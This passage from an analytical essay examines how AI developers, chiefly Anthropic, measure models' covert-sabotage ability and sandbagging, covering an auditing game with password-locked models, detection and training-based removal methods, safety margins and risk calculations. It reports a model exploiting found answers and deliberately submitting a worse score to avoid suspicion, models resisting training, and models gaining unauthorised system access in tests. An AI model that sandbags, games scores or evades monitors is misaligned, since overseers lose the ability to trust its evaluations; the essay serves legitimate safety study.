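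Mythos Preview would therefore have had difficulty secretly working out a well-judged false score. But Anthropic notes that subtle sandbagging may not require much step-by-step reasoning. A model could do slightly worse whenever it recognised a test, without calculating a target score. Anthropic also found that a technical error had given the software that assigns rewards access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes (training runs in which the model earns rewards for good results). Anthropic does not know whether this affected the model's written reasoning.

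The argument was stronger for Opus 4, which kept giving itself away in its visible reasoning. Anthropic pointed out that to fake this weakness, Opus 4 would have had to decide, outside its visible reasoning, that it was in a test and should incriminate itself. Mythos Preview gave itself away less often, so its failures are less reassuring in this respect.

### When the older model does better

Opus 4.6, the older model, did better than Mythos Preview at keeping a password secret and at acting at a chosen low rate when the prompt supplied a source of randomness. Anthropic calls this surprising. If results that fit the trend are evidence against sandbagging, these exceptions should be at least weak evidence for it.

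How much they should count depends on how often honest models break the trend. Suppose that there is initially a 1% chance that a model is sandbagging, and that a sandbagging model would beat its predecessor on 40% of tests. If an honest model would do so on 80% of tests, then one win and two losses raise the chance of sandbagging to 4.3%. If an honest model would do so on only 60%, the chance rises to just 1.5%. (Both figures treat the three tests as independent.)

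Anthropic's earlier results suggest that such reversals are fairly common. In the 2025 pilot, Opus 4 did significantly worse than the older Sonnet 3.7 on one version of the Subversion Strategy test. On another version, in the largest setting, Opus 4 won 75% of the time and Sonnet 3.7 won 6%. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that Opus 4 was deliberately deceiving its testers, and suggested that training had not developed the skill on which it did worse. Such uneven results make the two defeats of Mythos Preview less alarming, but they also make a smooth trend on SHADE-Arena weaker evidence of honesty.

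Anthropic also has specific explanations for the defeats. In the transcripts of the low-rate test, Mythos Preview talked itself out of acting. In the password test, it did about as well as the other models or slightly better in most situations, but it was easier to catch when the investigator wrote the beginning of its reply. Opus 4.5 had the same weakness. Anthropic argues that a sandbagging model of this ability would probably have failed in a less precise pattern.

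Anthropic also searched directly for sandbagging in its tests for dangerous capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher reviewed the 20 transcripts or excerpts that scored above a low cut-off. One contained behaviour related to sandbagging. Mythos Preview had found the correct answers to a prediction task and used them to build several unfairly accurate solutions. It then submitted one with a larger error, because a near-perfect score would have looked suspicious.

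The model's stated aim was to avoid an accusation of cheating, not to appear less capable. But the case shows that it can consider how a score will look and lower the score accordingly, which Anthropic had not seen earlier Claude models do in similar tests. However, the model wrote out this reasoning in plain language, as Anthropic's argument predicts. One case in 1,000 is not a sandbagging rate for the side-task tests, because none of the transcripts came from those tests and nobody knows how many cases the grader missed.

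Overall, Anthropic remained "moderately confident" that sandbagging had not undermined its results, but less confident than it had been for earlier models.

### How well researchers can detect it

The UK AI Security Institute has tested detection methods on models that were sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams of researchers. A red team prepared five models. It trained two, Cedar and Oak, to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm the hidden ability. The other three models were honest, although the red team gave two of them odd but harmless habits.

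A blue team then had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. A classification counted as correct if the team assigned a sandbagger at least a 90% chance of sandbagging, or an honest model at most a 50% chance.

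| Model | Sandbagging? | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Blue team's estimate, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tests | 25% (wrong) | 96% (right) |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking challenges | 93% (right) | 49% (wrong) |
| Baobab | No | 92% (wrong) | 92% (wrong) |
| Maple | No | 91% (wrong) | 49% (right) |
| Yew | No | 95% (wrong) | 95% (wrong) |

The team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase. It falsely accused all three honest models in the first phase and two of them in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar, the sandbagger it had missed, was the only model fit for deployment. In an easier practice game with five simpler models, it had caught one of two sandbaggers and made no false accusations.

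One detection out of two is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 1% to 99%, and Taylor and colleagues say their sample is too small to support statistical guarantees. But the game does show that a model can produce a believable low score without visible reasoning or other signs that a determined team will find. Cedar had been trained to perform like a weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

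It is only a partial counterexample, because the red team directly trained the behaviour into the models. Taylor and colleagues think that, without such training, sandbagging by today's models would probably not reliably escape detection, though they offer no strong assurance. Their game also used tests with clear right answers rather than covert side tasks.

Other detection methods have had mixed results. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that a small model told to underperform on multiple-choice questions favoured certain answer positions, even after researchers shuffled the options. The paper covers one model and one instruction, and warns that a more sophisticated sandbagger would not produce this telltale pattern. A survey of the field in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on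 attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes, which look for deception in a model's internal activity, vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

### Removing sandbagging instead of detecting it

Training revealed the hidden ability more reliably than the other methods did. The blue team fine-tuned models on a single example of a stronger model solving one of the test problems, which restored all of Cedar's hidden ability. The team ran out of time to train Yew, or to train any model on the hacking challenges. When the researchers trained Oak on those challenges after the game, its score on them rose by about 35 percentage points.

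Oak's password had raised that score by only 13 points, so the example must have taught the model something as well as unlocking the ability it was hiding. Honest models sometimes improved too, and Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions. Improvement after training is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging. But for an inability argument, the developer mainly needs to know how well the model can do, not why it scored low before. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the kind of task in the test instead of relying on detection.

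To check Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried better prompts and a variant with fewer refusals, but similar methods failed to expose the sandbaggers in the game. New prompts improved Cedar less than they improved some honest models, and training the models not to refuse improved none of them, although that method had worked in earlier studies. Mythos Preview's lack of improvement is therefore good evidence that refusals were not holding it back, but very weak evidence against deliberate underperformance. Anthropic similarly says that it can't rule out sandbagging with other motives without fine-tuning on the task.

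Training on examples may be harder for covert sabotage than for science questions. Taylor and colleagues note that for open-ended work, nobody may be able to supply a good example answer. Training on different tasks is not a reliable substitute, because it had no effect on Oak, a model that sandbagged on only one kind of test.

*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) addresses the case where the people or models checking the work can't fully judge its quality. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* describes the experiment. A red team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time when instructed. A blue team then tried to recover the model's ability using much weaker models as supervisors. Fine-tuning on examples combined with reinforcement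 learning reliably recovered that ability in mathematics, science and programming.

The method works only if the model can't distinguish training from deployment. According to MATS, a research programme that lists the study, a model that can tell them apart may do its best in training and resume sandbagging afterwards. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models trained to resist reinforcement learning could do so on biosecurity and AI research tasks while performing normally on unrelated work.

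### Leaving a margin for missed ability

If testers can't be sure they have seen a model's best performance, a developer can add a safety margin by setting its threshold below the rate it considers dangerous. If a stealth success rate of 10% would be dangerous and the real rate could be up to five times the measured one, the developer should claim incapability only if the measured rate is below 2%. The model from the start of this section, with a measured rate of 4% and a real rate of 20%, would then correctly fail. If the developer allowed only for a factor of two, the threshold would be 5% and the model would pass.

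If the measured success rate is lower than the real one, the estimate of risk will also be too low. If overseers catch 30% of attempts, a measured success rate of 1% implies a 3.2% chance that the model succeeds before they catch it. If the real rate is 5%, the chance is 14%.

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has published a numerical limit for stealth, so neither has a margin below such a limit. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds in cybersecurity do apply the principle of leaving a margin. For stealth, the published results don't yet provide a sound basis for choosing a number.

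Some test conditions change the measured rate much more than others. Better prompts made no significant difference to Mythos Preview's overall rate on SHADE-Arena. Hiding the reasoning of Opus 4.6 multiplied its rate by about 2.6 in February 2026, and the choice of monitor changed Mythos Preview's Linux result by a factor of about four. But hiding the reasoning gives the model an unrealistic advantage, and a developer can correct for the monitor's effect by using the right monitor. The most relevant factor would be how much the rate rises after task-specific training, which Anthropic has not measured for Mythos Preview.

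A developer could estimate the margin on an older model, by comparing its success rate under ordinary testing with its rate after the most thorough elicitation, and then apply that ratio to the new model. This assumes that the new model's hidden ability is proportionally no greater, which becomes less safe as models get better at recognising tests. A wide margin could also make a developer give up the inability argument unnecessarily. With a factor of five, Mythos Preview's 4–5% would count as 20–25%, which is above a 10% limit.

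Multiplying the measured rate by a fixed safety margin doesn't protect against a model that fails on purpose, because such a model could score zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. Applying the margin to the upper confidence bound helps only a little. After 300 independent failures the bound is 1%, and five times that is 5%, so a model that could really succeed 60% of the time would still pass a 10% limit.

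## How a success rate becomes a statement about risk

Even a carefully measured stealth success rate shows only how often a model succeeds when it tries. A verdict such as "very low risk" also depends on how likely the model is to try and how much harm a success would do. Anthropic gets from the rate to the verdict in several steps and relies on the rate more often than the basic argument suggests.

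The verdict concerns very serious harm. In its April 2026 update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of major harm from later, more powerful AI systems. It cites a rise of at least 50% in the likelihood of a "transformative global catastrophe" as an example of a very large increase. A falsified result that researchers soon corrected would fall far short of that.

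### From the rate to the verdict

For Mythos Preview, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To cause harm through a risk pathway, the model must attempt the harmful action, and the attempt must succeed.
2. When testers tell the model to complete a hidden side task, it seldom does so without arousing suspicion.
3. A model this poor at hiding an assigned task would probably have failed to hide dangerous goals of its own from the alignment assessment.
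4. The assessment found no such goals, so the model is unlikely to attempt serious harm.
5. If it did make an attempt, monitoring and security measures would probably stop it, again because it is poor at acting covertly.
6. Serious harm would require two unlikely things to happen, so the risk is very low.

Anthropic calls its judgements about attempts and about success the two "pillars" of its estimate, and it lists tests of covert ability among the evidence for both.

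The same tests also support a less obvious part of the case, which is Anthropic's experience with earlier models. Those models showed no warning signs of dangerous goals in use, but that record is reassuring only if they could not have hidden such goals. Anthropic relies on its earlier findings about their limited covert abilities to rule this out. A low success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 therefore supports a conclusion about Mythos Preview.

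Anthropic believes that, at current capability levels, the most worrying kinds of misalignment would leave detectable signs in training data. It describes an exception, "deceptive alignment", in which a model conceals its misaligned reasoning and deliberately produces data that looks harmless. Ruling this out requires some confidence that the model is bad at concealment.

Some of the evidence barely depends on stealth. Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked whether its training tasks might reward a model for seeking power, and found nothing concerning. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.5 score each training environment for this risk from 0 to 100. None scored above 18, excluding a few where the grader failed to run. Anthropic had also deliberately tried to create misaligned models, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle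 misalignment. But that work used older models, and Anthropic says its confidence that the finding still applies is significantly limited because Mythos Preview is more capable.

### How the wording changed

| Published | Main models covered | Overall risk | Claim about covert ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Cannot reliably carry out complex sabotage while avoiding detection |
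| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from the alignment assessment |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | Not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low | Unlikely to have strong covert capabilities |

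In the pilot report on Opus 4, the stealth success rate was one piece of evidence among many. Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They did not consider these points enough on their own, so they also examined the most important risk pathways one at a time.

By February 2026, Anthropic's argument about goals rested on three claims: that its training was relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, that the alignment assessment had found none in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. The side-task results mainly support the third claim. Anthropic did not think any of the three was enough on its own. The sabotage chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from the same month, opens with the first two.

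The success rate mattered more for Mythos Preview because Anthropic could no longer rely on the model's general incompetence and gave less weight to its resemblance to earlier models. The evidence on stealth had also become slightly worse. Anthropic still called the risk "very low" but said it was higher than before, and that it would need to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

These verdicts don't all describe the same risk, so their adjectives can't be compared directly. The February report on Opus 4.6 covered "catastrophic outcomes" and included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the April update covered "significantly harmful outcomes" and excluded honest mistakes. The February report also considered two pathways outside Anthropic, through other AI companies and through governments. Anthropic left these out in April because Mythos Preview was not generally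 available, and included them again in August.

### The August 2026 calculation

The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is built on eight claims, the first of which is "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Covert capability here means a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate it and limit the harm it can do.

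The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* explains how the other claims fit together. Anthropic divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment and breaks each down in the same way:

risk = chance that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm not prevented

It then adds the three results. Misalignment is "known" if Anthropic has reason to think it exists. Unknown misalignment is "pervasive" if it would appear in a wide range of situations, and "context-dependent" if it would appear in so few that testing might miss it. The ratings below follow the blog post's interpretation of the report.

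| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Not rated separately | Low | Low |

Covert ability affects most of the ratings, although this formula has no term for it. Anthropic repeatedly argues that it has seen no sign of some form of misalignment and probably would have if the misalignment existed. If models could hide such signs, most of those ratings would lose support at once. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic accepts this dependence. He thinks the claim about covert ability is probably true for now, but he is sceptical of the specific evidence for it.

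The stealth success rate is only part of that evidence. Anthropic also considers how well models reason without writing anything down, whether they can keep a subject out of their written reasoning, and whether they can choose good moments to act. A higher rate would weaken the claim, but the report contains no calculation of how much risk an extra percentage point would add.

An argument can have a sizeable chance of failing even when each of its steps is likely to hold. In another claim, about most reversible harm from internal use, the report sets out Anthropic's earlier argument about repeated attempts as four likely steps: the model tries more than once, monitors can see many of the attempts, they catch at least one, and the company limits the damage. If each step had a 95% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 81% of the time. At 90% each, that falls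 to about 66%.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the overall rating then rose from "very low" in February to "low" in August. The change had little to do with stealth rates. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating out of caution, citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

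Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Somebody had mistakenly connected the test environments to the internet, and the models had been told that they were in a simulation. Although the models were not attempting covert sabotage, the cases matter here because Anthropic treats an absence of warning signs as evidence, and one case, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, happened in January 2026 but was discovered only in August. Anthropic published its report on that model between those dates. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, which makes the record considerably more informative than it was in February.

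### Working backwards from a tolerated risk

Readers can't tell from Anthropic's adjectives what stealth success rate would have changed the verdict. A developer could derive such a rate from the risk it is willing to accept. The inputs below are invented.

Suppose the developer tolerates a 1-in-10,000 chance of serious sabotage over a model's whole time in use, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the model would try it. The chance of success, given that it tries, must then be no more than 1%, because 1% of 1% is 1 in 10,000.

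That 1% covers the whole series of attempts, so the developer still has to convert it into a limit for each attempt. If p is the stealth success rate and q is the chance of catching an attempt, the chance of succeeding before being caught is p / (p + q), as explained earlier. Setting this equal to the tolerated chance of success, s, gives

p = q × s / (1 − s)

If 90% of attempts are caught and s is 1%, the limit is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.99, or about 0.9%. The table gives the limit for other inputs.

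| Chance that the model would try | Tolerated chance of success if it tries | Highest stealth rate, 90% of attempts caught | Highest stealth rate, 30% of attempts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 0.01% | 100% | No limit | No limit |

A stealth success rate of 4.5%, the middle of the range reported for Claude Opus 5, is five times the limit in the second row. If overseers caught 90% of attempts, the model would have a 4.8% chance of succeeding before it was caught, so the chance that it would try must be below about 0.2%. If they caught only 30%, the chance that it would try would have to be below about 0.08%.

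In the last row of the table, the model is so unlikely to attempt sabotage that the developer could tolerate a 100% success rate and would not need to show that the model is incapable. At the top of the table, the safety argument depends almost entirely on inability, and the required success rate is too low for any published test to establish. Supporting even the 0.9% limit at 95% confidence would take about 330 independent attempts without a success.

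The limits also depend on how many successes the harm requires. If a saboteur needed two separate successes before being caught, the tolerated chance for each would be the square root of 1%, or 10%. If 90% of attempts were caught, the highest acceptable stealth rate would rise from 0.9% to 10%.

Choosing the tolerated risk is partly an ethical decision. Anthropic gives a 50% rise in the likelihood of catastrophe as an example of a very large increase. If the likelihood were otherwise 10%, one serious success with that effect would raise it to 15%. A 1-in-10,000 chance of such a success would then add 1 in 200,000 to the overall chance of catastrophe. This calculation gives people a shared number to discuss, though they could reasonably disagree about whether it is acceptable and who should decide.

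The overall risk also depends heavily on what the other adjectives mean. Anthropic described the chance that Opus 4.6 had coherent dangerous goals as "very low". If that means 1%, a 4.8% chance of success gives an overall risk of about 1 in 2,100. If it means 0.1%, the risk is about 1 in 21,000. Most readers would accept either 1% or 0.1% as "very low", but only 0.1% keeps the overall risk within the invented limit.

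### When both parts rest on the same tests

Multiplying the chance of an attempt by the chance of success gives the right answer only if errors in the two estimates are independent. Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent", and some are, but the tests of covert ability are an exception. If they understate what a model can do, the alignment assessment may also have missed dangerous goals, and monitoring may miss the attempts.

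Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that its covert-ability tests are about right and a 10% chance that they are badly wrong. If they are right, the clean alignment assessment leaves a 0.6% chance that the model would try, and an attempt would succeed 5% of the time. If they are wrong, the chances are 5% and 50%. (The 0.6% and 5% come from the earlier example of a model that could stay hidden from an assessment either 5% or half of the time.)

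| | Tests about right (90% likely) | Tests badly wrong (10% likely) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model would try | 0.6% | 5% | 1.04% |
| It would succeed if it tried | 5% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Both | 0.03% | 2.5% | 0.28% |

Multiplying the two averages (1.04% × 9.5%) gives about 1 in 1,000. The real figure is 0.28%, or about 1 in 360, because the cases where the model would try are also the cases where it would succeed. A developer that ignored the possibility of bad tests would get 0.03%, about nine times too low.

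In this example, 90% of the total risk comes from the possibility that the tests are badly wrong. Halving the 5% chance of success in the first column would reduce the total by only about 5%, while raising confidence in the tests from 90% to 95% would reduce it by about 45%. Once a measured stealth rate is fairly low, a developer may gain more from checking that the rate is accurate, for example by training a model on the test tasks, than from lowering it further.

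The same problem affects the August report's longer formula. Anthropic's claim about covert ability supports both the first and the last of its three factors, so they are not fully separate barriers. The report is more careful than a simple multiplication, since it gives only a weak rating to the chance of preventing harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz thinks even that is too generous. If such misalignment existed, Anthropic would already have failed to detect it, so he sees little reason to expect the company to prevent the harm.

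### What reviewers accepted and what they disputed

Two teams reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot: METR, from outside the company, and Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, represented by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. Both saw unpublished evidence. According to Bowman and colleagues, both endorsed the assessed level of risk but questioned some of the reasoning and evidence.

Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with the reviews and that more time might have settled some of the disagreements. The review process led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of the threats. It also contributed to training changes meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Those training changes could lower later models' stealth success rates.

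METR reached a similar position on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk was very low but considered several supporting claims weak. Some of its confidence came from the weeks the model had already been in public use without a major incident. That evidence is useful because it doesn't come from an artificial test, but how useful depends on what a dangerous model would have done in those weeks.

Suppose there was a 1% chance that a model had dangerous goals before its record was considered. If a model with such goals would have caused a visible incident half of the time, a clean record lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If it would have done so 10% of the time, because it was patient or good at hiding, the chance falls only to 0.9%. So METR's additional evidence is weaker against the kind of model a stealth test is supposed to rule out than against clumsy or impulsive ones.

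In 2026, Redwood Research argued that current alignment assessments do not strongly support their conclusion. If that is right, the risk calculation needs a much higher probability that the model would attempt sabotage. If that probability is 5%, the tolerated risk is 1 in 10,000 and 90% of attempts are caught, the stealth success rate would have to stay below about 0.2%. Anthropic has a partial answer in its reports, since it never claimed that the alignment assessment was sufficient by itself. But its other arguments also rely on limited covert ability, so they don't fully make up for a weak assessment.

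Outside reviewers have had varying access to the evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August argument on METR's behalf. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Such a review can find gaps in the argument, but it cannot independently confirm the success rates the argument relies on.

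METR had much more access when it reviewed a different chapter, on the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger. For covert sabotage, reviewers have no published threshold to check. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz summarizes METR's position on the August report as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

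Mowshowitz leans towards calling the misalignment risk "medium", and he objects to Anthropic's suggestion that its arguments still supported "very low". The August total includes misalignment that somebody deliberately causes, for instance by corrupting training data. Anthropic rates that part "low", and a total can't be lower than one of its parts. Mowshowitz also points out that nobody has strictly defined "very low", "low" and "medium", so the final rating is somewhat impressionistic.

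He also objects to the claim that eight pathways are enough to cover the whole threat. A developer that lists eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with them has shown little about a ninth, because it designed its defences with the eight in mind. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic* contains a milder version of the same complaint, that Anthropic's case for the list amounts to having tried its best to think of pathways. A low stealth success rate on tasks modelled on the known pathways may therefore be little evidence about a form of sabotage that nobody thought to test.

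### What would change the assessment

In its August report, Anthropic lists several possibilities that would undermine its conclusion. Models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as models grow. Models might also recognise tests more often than researchers think, and some forms of context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find than expected.

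The concern that models may recognise tests affects both halves of the argument. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's view that such awareness could make behavioural tests weaker evidence about alignment. Models might also know more about Anthropic's oversight than researchers believe, which would reduce confidence in monitoring. Evidence of either would count against the verdict even if the measured stealth success rate did not change.

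For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied on an argument from earlier models' clean records. Warning signs in real use or a dramatic jump in capability would also undo that argument. In April, Anthropic added that the errors it had found in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security did not pose significant risks with Mythos Preview, but that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

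In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic places the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling what appears in its extended thinking and at completing covert side tasks. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging, no overtly malicious actions and no long-running deception, but a clean record is weaker evidence of good behavior when a model is better at hiding what it does.

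A developer can measure a stealth success rate only once it has a model to test, which is a problem because ability can change suddenly with scale. OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that developers should make safety cases before frontier training begins. At that stage, an inability argument would have to rest on forecasts from earlier models. Those forecasts could miss a jump in ability, so the developer would need to plan safeguards in case they are too low. It could still commit in advance to the success rate at which it would abandon the argument, then test the model against that rate at intermediate stages of training.
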